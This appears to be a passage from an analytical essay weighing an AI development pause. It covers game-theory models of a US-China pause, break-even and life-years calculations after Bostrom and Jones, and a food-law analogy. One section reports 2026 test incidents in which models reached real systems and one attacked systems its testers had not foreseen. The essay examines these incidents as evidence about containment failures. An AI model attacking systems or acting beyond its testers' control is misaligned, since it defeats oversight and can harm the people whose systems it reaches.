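Gan chose the values that each government puts on survival, control and monitoring, so the dates are illustrations and are very sensitive to those choices. When Gan used the scenario's own risks and lowered the leader's full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the agreement lasted only a few days at the original monitoring cost, because governments that see less danger gain less from cooperating.

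### The argument that a pause would backfire

In 2023, some AI researchers argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. They thought safety research depends on testing ideas on real systems and correcting mistakes, and that a pause would leave researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test. As evidence, they said safety researchers had achieved little in the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, with no general-purpose AI to study.

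They also expected a dangerous jump in capability when the pause ended. If chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. During the pause, development would move to secret labs and to countries with weaker rules. A worldwide ban could prevent that, but they feared that a body strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

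The argument about GPT-4 is mostly outdated, because the labs did not pause and researchers would have far more capable models to study during a pause today. Its logic still applies, because some failures may appear only in models stronger than today's. Gan's first model includes a case like this, in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful. In that case, a one-year pause still cuts the risk from 75% to 30% if it begins at once, or to 27% if it begins at the best time, after 9.2 months. On these assumptions, waiting for better models before pausing lowers the risk by only three more percentage points.

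Supporters of a pause can answer the argument about a sudden jump by proposing to limit chips as well as training, or to lift the restrictions gradually. The 2023 critics replied that politicians were unlikely to manage an orderly ending, and that even a gradual one would allow faster progress than if there had been no pause. Gan's result also depends on whether faster progress is more dangerous.

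The argument about foreign competitors depends on how long the pause lasts. The Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up, which is consistent with the 12 months in Gan's model. Most countries that ignored a ten-year pause would have time to catch up, even if they could no longer copy the leaders. The institute's reply about competitors therefore works for the pause it proposed in 2023 but not for the ban it proposed in 2025, which would need international enforcement.

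The critics' most lasting point is that people should compare realistic policies. An ideal version of either policy, whether a perfect worldwide pause or orderly development with good safety research, will look better than a badly run version of the other. Such comparisons don't help a government that can expect mistakes whichever policy it chooses.

### Who decides that it is safe to resume

Once the 2026 bill's pause ended, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI. They would also need federal approval before deploying it, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would end when a regulator was working, which is easy to check but depends on what the government does and not directly on how dangerous AI is. An agency that quickly adopted weak rules could end the pause while the risk was still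 high, and a deadlocked agency could prolong it after researchers had solved the main problems.

The 2025 statement makes scientific consensus on safety the condition for lifting the ban, which does not require zero risk. Experts can agree that a bridge is safe without believing that it can never collapse. But someone has to decide which scientists count and how many may disagree. Experts who put the risk at 5% and experts who put it at 75% may not agree for decades, so a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Consensus could also form too early if most of the experts with access to the strongest models worked for the companies that wanted to sell those models.

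Even a flawless proof of safety, seemingly the most demanding condition for ending a pause, would leave some risk. Mathematicians can prove that a program meets a precise specification, but nobody has written a specification that covers every way an AI system could cause a catastrophe. With a looser standard of proof, people would have to decide how much risk to accept.

### What a zero standard did to food law

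In 1958, the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, a food safety standard that left no room for small cancer risks. It prohibited regulators from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Congress added a similar rule for color additives in 1960. The clause also applied to some pesticide residues in processed food.

The rule became stricter over time even though its wording did not change. Chemists learned to detect traces thousands of times smaller than they could in the 1950s, and laboratories tested more substances on animals at high doses. Regulators therefore found more additives that caused cancer in some animal, and more food that contained them, even when the food was no more dangerous than before.

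The Food and Drug Administration tried to make an exception for trivial risks. It approved two dyes for use in cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after estimating their lifetime cancer risks at no more than 1 in 19 billion and 1 in 9 million. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed no such exception. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court applied the same strict reading to pesticides in processed food.

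The zero standard could increase the total risk from pesticides. Regulators had approved many older products before anyone tested them thoroughly, so a newer pesticide with a tiny cancer risk could fail the standard while farmers kept using an older, more harmful one. The rule eliminated one risk and left a larger one in place, as in zero-risk bias. However, the lawmakers of 1958 could not have foreseen how well chemists would learn to detect traces.

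Congress exempted pesticides from the Delaney Clause in 1996. The new law requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to a pesticide, and regulators have generally allowed a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in a million. Although the law allows some risk, it is stricter in other ways, covering raw as well as processed food and requiring extra protection for children. The original clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3 in food because the dye caused cancer in male rats, while stating that the way it does so does not occur in people.

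A zero standard for AI could run into the same problem. According to Roll Call, the 2026 bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. If regulators treated a single deceptive answer as proof of that capacity, better tests would disqualify more models, including some no more dangerous than those that had passed earlier. Companies would have a reason to avoid careful testing. And if the ban covered only new models, people might keep using older ones that were less safe.

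The comparison is limited because a trace of dye can harm only a few people, whereas one dangerous AI model might harm everyone. Regulators therefore have reason to accept much less risk from AI, but they can do that by setting a very low limit, without a rule that treats every detectable risk alike.

### A numerical limit

The AI Futures Project has proposed a limit of this kind. Outside assessors would estimate how much existential risk each frontier company was creating, and no company could exceed, for example, 1% a month. A company could resume development whenever it was below the limit, even if scientists still disagreed about the risk or nobody could prove that its models were safe. But assessors would struggle to tell 1% from 0.5% or 3%, and companies would press them to choose a lower figure.

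A monthly limit also allows more risk than it seems to. A company that stayed at 1% a month would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe within 30 months. With three such companies, the chance would be about 60%. The limit in Gan's first model, about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, guarantees only that total risk stays below about 77% over 30 months. The simulated risk is much lower, at 8% or less under the strictest safety program, because the monthly risk reaches the limit only near the end. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem, since a company that used up its allowance early would have to stop.

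Gan also found that a government may be unable to promise both a limit on risk and a date for resuming. In the model, a policy can keep monthly risk below the limit and delay AI by at most a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumed. If a lab slows down just enough to stay within the limit, the delay grows to 25 months when research is half as productive as assumed, and to 52 months when it is a quarter as productive.

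## Claims of certainty in arguments for proceeding

People who want to proceed with advanced AI also treat uncertain things as certain. Some describe deaths from disease as a sure loss, or defeat by China as the sure result of a pause. Others call a catastrophe impossible or the benefits of AI guaranteed. Each of these arguments can be made without claiming certainty, and some are strong in that form.

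### Deaths from disease and aging

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) answers the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. As an argument against a pause, the slogan runs like this:

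1. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, most of them within decades.
2. Superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.
3. A pause would therefore cost those lives for certain, while proceeding might cost none.
4. It is better to risk a loss than to accept a certain one.

People often gamble to avoid a sure loss, so this wording could persuade people whom the numbers alone would not. The deaths are as certain as anything in the debate, but it is uncertain how many of them a pause would cause. "Nobody builds it" describes a permanent ban. With a ten-year pause, the only additional deaths would be among people who died waiting for a treatment that AI would otherwise have produced in time.

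Some medical research might also continue during a pause. One reader of *The costs of caution*, a post about deaths that delaying AI could cause, commented that slowing large language models need not slow AI built for medicine. This is less true if general-purpose models do much of the medical research. The post first appeared on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Its author took the deaths from delay seriously but still wanted AI development to go a lot slower.

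Bostrom's own argument compares expected years of life and does not rely on a preference for gambling. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability *x*, or keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the risk would have to be below about 33%.

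This calculation gives certainty no extra weight, but it leaves out future generations and compares only launching now with never launching, whereas Bostrom's later models compare different launch dates. The average also hides large differences between people. If success adds 20 years, someone with 5 years left gains from any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left gains only if the risk is below 25%. People could not each decide whether to take the risk, as surgical patients can, because a superintelligence would expose everyone to the same danger.

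### Losing the race to China

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because "then we will lose our edge to China," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Trump put the stakes more simply in a post quoted by Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*: "Whoever wins AI, WINS." Together, their remarks suggest this argument:

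1. If the United States pauses, China will continue.
2. China will then overtake the United States.
3. The country that gets superintelligence first will dominate the other for good.
4. Chinese dominance would be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe from racing.

There is good evidence that China would not follow an American pause. Its foreign ministry said in September that it saw no reason to stop (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*). Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said at a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

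But both men and ministries were responding to calls from American executives, not to an offer of a treaty. Distrust may also partly explain the refusal. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. A deal that bound both countries might reduce that suspicion.

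Whether China would overtake depends on the length of the pause. In Gan's model, a rival six months behind needs a year to overtake. The claim that the winner's dominance would last goes furthest beyond the evidence. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats it as a separate premise, that AI could give one superpower a "decisive strategic advantage". An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese labs would probably follow closely behind an American breakthrough, so a lead would have to be decisive immediately. An essay in Lawfare argues that a country could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening annihilation. Nothing like this has ever happened, and a sudden jump in capability could prove these arguments wrong, but they are reason enough not to treat permanent defeat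 as settled.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the race argument without claiming certainty. On 6 December 2026 Amodei opposed an American pause unless China joined, called the chances of that "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The reasoning is that a country pausing alone would probably lose its lead and still face the danger from its rival's AI, but it gives up little by offering to pause together, even if the offer will probably fail. Amodei's company would lose business in an American pause, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

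This version is a serious objection to the domestic pause in Sanders's bill but a much weaker one to a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one.

### When a mutual pause suits both countries

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to ask when two self-interested countries would both pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

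In the model, each country chooses once whether to race or pause. A country that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that its superintelligence causes a catastrophe for everyone. A country that pauses puts safety first and, if it still wins, causes no catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C*. Uncertainty about the technology is represented by *σ*, and a higher *σ* makes a small lead or a burst of speed less decisive.

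Let *r* be the 15% risk and *L* a country's chance of losing when both follow the same policy. A country does at least as well by pausing as by racing when:

- its rival pauses and *C* ≥ *W* × *L* × (1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*))/*r* − 1
- its rival races and *C* ≥ (1 − *r*) × *W* × *L* × (e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1)/*r* − 1

Suppose the countries are level, so *L* = 0.5, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and *σ* = 0.1. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0.777/0.15 − 1, or about 1.6. The second gives about 8.9.

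These thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Subversion, Trust and Safe Harmony. The table shows the values of *C* that lead to each, depending on how likely the leading country is to win when both follow the same policy:

| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption: both race | Subversion: only the leader pauses | Trust: both pause or both race | Safe Harmony: both pause |
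|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | Never | 2.9 to 3.9 | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | Above 3.7 |

When the countries are level, a mutual pause is therefore stable once each government thinks a catastrophe would be at least 2.6 times as bad as its rival winning safely, with both measured against winning safely itself. But up to 8.9 times as bad, a race is stable too, because each country will race if it expects the other to. An American government that is sure China will race then has a reason to race itself, and its racing gives China the same reason.

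More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier. If *σ* is 0.2, the thresholds for level countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage has the same effect. If *W* is 0.7 and *σ* keeps its original value, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9.

The model's assumption that a country that pauses and wins creates no risk is also a claim of certainty, and it favors a pause. If that country's AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing gave the same speed advantage, the threshold for a mutual pause between level countries would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

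Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% chance of catastrophe after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for extinction is often around 5%. Their formulas assume that a country taking less risk also gains less speed, which keeps the thresholds low even for small risks. If a country could gain the same speed with only a 1% chance of catastrophe, a mutual pause between level countries would be stable only if *C* were at least 38. Someone who thinks the risk is small can therefore accept the model's logic and still expect a race.

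Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a mutual pause more likely. Their evidence is thin, because a poll from 2023 can't show whether worry was rising, and Trump has since revoked the Biden executive order they cite as a sign of government concern. They acknowledge that their model leaves out repeated moves, additional countries and the possibility that the loser builds superintelligence later.

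### Rounding a small risk to zero

In September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for AI companies to slow down. Two days later, Trump said that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The same month, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030.

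Huang's claim is narrower than Trump's because it covers only the next few years. Huang also called concerns about AI safety legitimate and said that companies should go as fast as they can, "but not faster than we should," according to Hong. A few weeks earlier, Huang had said only that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science, and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026) notes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that the earlier statement about science was a claim about evidence rather than probability. Poor evidence is a reason to be unsure, and someone who is unsure shouldn't put the probability at zero.

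One argument for proceeding is that a catastrophe will not happen, so a pause would prevent nothing and would only do harm by delaying some benefits. The number of people a catastrophe would kill is irrelevant if its probability is zero, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone alive means about 8 million expected deaths. A low risk before 2030 is also weak evidence about the risk in 2035 from systems that companies develop in the meantime.

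An opponent of a pause can admit a small risk and still have a good argument. Suppose a pause would halve the 0.1% risk. It would then prevent about 4 million expected deaths among people now alive, roughly as many as die worldwide in 24 days. If AI would soon prevent most deaths from disease and aging, a pause that delayed this by more than a month would cause more deaths among those people than it prevented. This argument depends on estimating the risk as low and the benefits as high, and on leaving out future generations.

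### Demanding proof of danger

A person can avoid estimating how likely harm is by demanding proof of danger. *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development*, from the news digest Improve the News, sums up one view as "Regulating what hasn't been built yet is backwards thinking." On this view, governments should restrict only what someone has shown to be dangerous, and since nobody can show that about a system that doesn't exist, they should leave its development alone.

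Arguments for proceeding require extra certainty when they set proof of danger as the standard for blocking a system. Waiting for proof can work for a faulty car brake, because the manufacturer can recall the cars after the first accidents. It works badly if the first clear proof might be a catastrophe. Under expected utility theory, the worse it would be to allow a dangerous system by mistake, the less evidence a government should need before blocking a system.

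A better reason to be wary of regulating systems nobody has built is that lawmakers may guess wrong about what will make them dangerous. This favors adopting only light measures until the evidence is stronger. Reuters reported that Johnson, for example, opposes a moratorium but supports independent auditors and more transparency from developers. Those measures could provide some of the missing evidence.

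### What the 2026 incidents show

People can also disagree about what existing evidence proves. In August 2026, Londoño replied to a letter in which Sanders called for a pause. Sanders had cited incidents during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as a Stanford team's use of AI to create new viruses.

Londoño blames the Anthropic and Meta incidents on human error. The testers accidentally gave the models internet access, and Anthropic's model treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. This explanation comes largely from the companies, which have an interest in blaming the test rather than the product. If it is right, the incidents are weak evidence that the models had harmful goals, because a model trying to follow its instructions might have done the same. But they are good evidence that companies make mistakes in containing their models, and the same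 mistake could do more damage with a more capable model.

Londoño accepts that the OpenAI incident was a stronger case of losing control, since the model attacked systems in a way its testers had not foreseen, but concludes that companies should improve their tests rather than pause. This is a reasonable response to an accident that people could contain, but it gives little reassurance about one they could not.

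The reply also claims that giving defenders frontier models "ensures that they remain one step ahead of attackers." Yet the same passage says attackers can make up for weaker models by using more people. A more cautious claim, that defenders will usually do better if they get the strongest models first, is plausible. It counts against a pause mainly if attackers can get better models from countries that haven't paused.

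Londoño is partly right about the viruses. They infect bacteria and overcame some that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so they might lead to treatments for drug-resistant infections. But Londoño calls the result a positive development and "not a negative one", when it could easily be both. It also shows that AI can help design working viruses, which is worrying if someone can apply the method to viruses that infect people. Both Sanders and Londoño would need to show that a pause would affect this kind of work, because the Stanford team used models trained on genomes, and a pause limited to the largest general-purpose systems might not cover them.

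### Benefits that depend on success

Londoño writes that a pause "will stop these sorts of breakthroughs from happening." Trump has said that AI will bring "more good than bad", according to Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*. Both statements leave out conditions. For stronger AI to bring the largest benefits people hope for:

- the systems must do what their developers intend;
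- they must then produce the treatments or economic growth;
- ordinary people must be able to get them;
- governments must prevent the same systems from causing war or tyranny.

If each of the four conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who treats the benefits as assured is showing pseudocertainty. Barnett (2026) is more careful in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, and bases the case for speeding up AI on *expected* benefits for billions of people alive today, which can be large even if they are far from guaranteed.

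Bostrom's calculation can include this uncertainty. Suppose that people who survive the arrival of superintelligence have only some chance of getting the longer life, and otherwise live their usual 40 years. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching still raises life expectancy then becomes:

| Chance that survivors get the longer life | If it is 1,400 years | If it is 60 years |
|---|---|---|
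| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |

Doubts about whether AI will extend people's lives hardly weaken Bostrom's argument if the gain could be many centuries, but they weaken it a great deal if the gain would be only 20 years. The table also assumes that survivors who miss out are no worse off than today, so a serious chance of lasting tyranny would lower every figure in it. If a pause gave people time to make success or wide access more likely, it would raise the chance of the benefits it delayed.

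## Pausing and proceeding compared without extra weight for certainty

The value of a pause depends on how much risk it removes and how much of AI's benefit it gives up. Under expected utility, a short formula gives the point where the two balance. The formula gives certainty no extra weight, so comparing its results with those of prospect theory shows which kinds of pause people are likely to overvalue.

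### The break-even cost of a pause

Let *p*₀ be the risk of extinction from proceeding and *p*₁ the risk that remains with a pause. Give extinction a value of 0 and success without a pause a value of 1. A pause costs a share *c* of the value of success, for instance because some people die before new treatments arrive, so success after a pause is worth 1 − *c*. The expected utilities are:

- Proceeding: 1 − *p*₀
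- Pausing: (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *c*)

Pausing is better when the second is larger than the first. Dividing both by 1 − *p*₁ and solving for *c* gives:

*c* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₁)

The right-hand side is the break-even cost, the largest cost at which pausing is still as good as proceeding. When little risk remains, the break-even cost is close to the number of percentage points of risk that pausing removes. When a lot of risk remains, it is much higher, because people bear the cost of a delay only if they survive.

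| Risk without and with a pause | Break-even cost under expected utility | With decision weights | With decision weights and value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 0 | 5.0% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| 10% and 5% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| 50% and 40% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 7.5% |

The third column replaces each probability with the decision weight that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses. For the cut from 10% to 5%, that gives (0.170 − 0.111)/(1 − 0.111), or 6.6%. The last column also applies their value function, with losses measured from success without a pause. Losing 5% of the benefits then feels about 7% as bad as losing everything, so people tolerate less delay.

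Suppose a pause would reduce the value of success by 8%. A person who chose by the last column would accept the pause to eliminate a 5% risk but not to cut a 50% risk to 40%. A person who maximized expected utility would reject it in the first case and accept it in the second. Switching to expected utility therefore weakens the case for a pause presented as eliminating a small risk and strengthens the case for one that partly reduces a large risk. It makes little difference to the case for cutting a risk from 10% to 5%. The direction of these changes is more reliable than their size, because the weights come from gambles over small amounts of money.

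### Years of life lost by waiting

The formula does not determine the size of *c*. Bostrom measures it in years of life for people now alive. The heart patient in his comparison is at risk without the surgery, unlike someone who refuses to play Russian roulette. The patient can wait for a more skillful surgeon but may die first.

In Bostrom's basic model, people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which falls to 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence. These rates imply that a delay of *t* years costs

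*c* = (1 − 40/1,400) × (1 − e^(−*t*/40))

That is 2.4% for one year and 21.5% for ten. Safety research lowers the risk from launching by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows how long Bostrom found it best to wait, and the last column gives the risk, calculated from the same model, at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | Risk at which to stop waiting |
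|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

When research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting another year at a risk of 19% would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, which would roughly offset the lives lost by waiting. Faster research makes it worth waiting until the risk is much lower, but it also reaches that level sooner, so the longest waits occur when research is fairly slow and the starting risk is high.

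These answers depend on how much people value distant years. Suppose each year counts 3% less than the one before. At a starting risk of 50% with no safety progress, the best choice then changes from launching at once to never launching, because a 1,400-year life is worth less than twice a 40-year life. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Valuing later years less barely changes the loss from a one-year pause, so it matters much more for permanent bans than for short pauses.

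In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, ignores what people actually want, and says nothing about consent. Häggström expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The Australian survey gives some support to the objection about what people want, since half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, though they were offered a much smaller gain in lifespan. The demand for consent is harder to apply only to proceeding, because people who would die during a pause have not agreed to that either. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

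Another objection to the result is that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and would gain little from further years. If so, the young would have much to lose from an early launch and the old would have little to gain, so the best wait would be much longer. Bostrom replies that people's reluctance to live longer mostly reflects the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their remaining months, but weak evidence about the value of extra centuries.

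The harm from waiting also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Bostrom considers a case in which the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

### What faster growth is worth

A pause also delays economic growth. Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mostly on *γ*, the number economists use for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become.

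| What AI brings | *γ* close to 1 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Jones starts from the estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If *γ* is 2, this implies that the average American already has six-sevenths of the highest well-being that consumption can provide, so even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, because their value is not capped in this way.

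These cutoffs fit the break-even formula. If never using the AI brings the risk to zero, *p*₁ is 0 and the break-even cost equals *p*₀. Each figure in the table is therefore also the share of the value of success that would be lost under a permanent ban. Bostrom's 97% can be read the same way. The two papers differ so much partly because Jones assumes AI doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom assumes it raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400.

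Jones notes that the model omits safety spending and the possibility of delaying AI until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had produced solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. In the corrected version, some pause was optimal in certain cases.

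One of Jones's calculations compares using AI now with never using it. When Jones gave future generations more weight and assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90%, because longer lives would benefit every later generation. This looks like a strong argument against a permanent ban, even for people who care about the distant future. But if ordinary medicine would eventually halve the death rate anyway, or if people could use AI safely after a pause, most of those generations would get the longer lives even if people didn't use AI now.

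### When future generations count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered how delay affects everyone who might ever live. He conservatively estimated that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

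The same reasoning counts heavily against a permanent ban if humanity needs superintelligence to reach that future, because the ban would then lose almost everything that extinction would. But the reasoning supports a pause of any realistic length, as long as the pause lowers the risk and eventually ends.

Bostrom had already considered the interests of existing people in his 2003 essay, although Häggström finds his recent focus on them uncharacteristic. The essay said that someone who cares only about existing people must balance their risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. The 2026 paper works out the numbers for that view and does not retract the earlier argument.

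In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Barnett objects that an asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity might go on to settle the galaxy themselves. Humanity's destruction would then be terrible for the eight billion people alive now, but not astronomical in Bostrom's sense.

This objection overturns Bostrom's conclusion only if an AI civilization would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one, or more. Suppose a catastrophe leads to a future worth a share *a* of success. The largest loss worth accepting for a pause is then multiplied by 1 − *a*. If the future would last a billion years, a ten-year pause loses only one part in 100 million of it. A pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point would therefore still be worthwhile unless *a* were at least about 0.999999. Someone might put *a* that high if they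 think an AI civilization is as likely to be better than a human one as to be worse, but they could not if they think it might contain no conscious beings and so nothing of value.

Barnett's other objection is stronger. Nobody can reliably predict how a housing policy will work out over 30 years, so claims about billions of years deserve little confidence. A supporter of delay has to show that delay would permanently improve the distant future, not merely postpone the same outcome. If the effects of a pause fade, the comparison depends only on how pausing and proceeding would affect people alive today.

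Delay has a downside even for someone who gives full weight to future generations, because another catastrophe might come first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk from AI against such background dangers, and Binder was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, and superintelligence would remove them, a ten-year pause adds about a 1% chance that civilization ends. The expected loss from that risk is a million times the loss from the ten years of delay alone.

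The table compares these ways of counting on the same scale. The growth figures use Jones's assumptions, with *γ* = 2, and assume that a pause delays the benefits without changing them.

| What counts | One-year pause | Ten-year pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, if AI adds 1,360 | 2.4% | 21.5% | 97% |
| Years of life, if AI adds 20 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 33% |
| Growth | 0.2% | 1.6% | 4.9% |
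| Growth and half the death rate | 0.6% | 5.8% | 29% |
| A billion-year future, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other dangers | 0.1% | 1% | Up to 100% |

### Where the answer changes

The risk estimates Gan cites range from the AI researchers' medians of 5% to 10% up to the AI Futures Project's 75%, with the forecasters at 25%. Barnett considers the risk of extinction very low and doubts that delay would reduce it much. These estimates cover different periods, and some are for extinction while others are for people losing control of AI. The table treats them all as extinction risks, which probably makes a pause look better than it should for the estimates about losing control.

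The table shows the longest pause that would be worthwhile if only the lifespans of people now alive counted and superintelligence would give survivors 1,400 years:

| Risk from proceeding | Pause removes a tenth of it | Pause removes half | Pause removes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 5 months | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| 25% | 1.4 years | 6.4 years | 12 years |
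| 75% | 12 years | 40 years | 59 years |

If the risk from AI is below about 21.5%, existing people would lose more years of life from a ten-year pause than they would gain, even if it eliminated the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the pause is worthwhile only if it would bring the risk below about 4.5%. For someone who puts it at 75%, bringing it below 69% would be enough. So the more pessimistic someone is about AI, the less a long pause has to reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

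Longer pauses are worthwhile if AI would do less for survivors. If it would add only 20 years of life, halving the risk would justify a pause of up to 3.4 years at an initial risk of 5%, 7.8 years at 10% and 37 years at 25%. At 75%, existing people would do better if AI were never launched, because even at half that risk they would expect to lose more years than they gained.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. For people now alive, the formula supports both judgments, whether AI would add 20 years of life or 1,360. If future generations count in full and other dangers pose a 0.1% yearly risk, the ten-year delay would do about as much harm as good.

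Most Australians in the 2026 survey chose differently, supporting a ten-year delay that would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. That delay would break even at a loss of 4.5%. Existing people would lose more than that by waiting under either assumption about lifespans, so many supporters may have been counting future generations, or doubting that AI would extend anyone's life by even a few years.

The starting risk estimate also determines how much disruption is worth accepting. In one of Gan's policies, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI at the original pace. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, and the risk falls from 75% to 8%. That reduction would justify losing up to 73% of the value, so the policy would be well worth it even if those services were AI's only benefit. If the risk started at 7.5% and fell by the same proportion,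 the reduction would justify losing only about 7%, and a 13% loss would be too high.

### Learning during a pause and being able to resume

The pauses compared so far have had fixed lengths. A government can use what it learns during a pause to decide when to resume, and this can make a pause worthwhile even when no pause of fixed length would be.

Suppose AI is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 2% risk of extinction, or dangerous, with a 38% risk. Nobody knows which, so the risk from proceeding is 20%. One year of testing would reveal the answer without making AI any safer. If it turned out to be dangerous, nine more years of work would cut the risk to 5%. Using Bostrom's costs of 2.4% for one year and 21.5% for ten, the options have these values:

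| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Proceed now | 0.80 |
| Pause for one year, then resume whatever the tests find | 0.78 |
| Pause for ten years whatever the tests find | At most 0.77 |
| Pause for one year, then resume only if AI is fairly safe, and otherwise wait nine more years | 0.85 |

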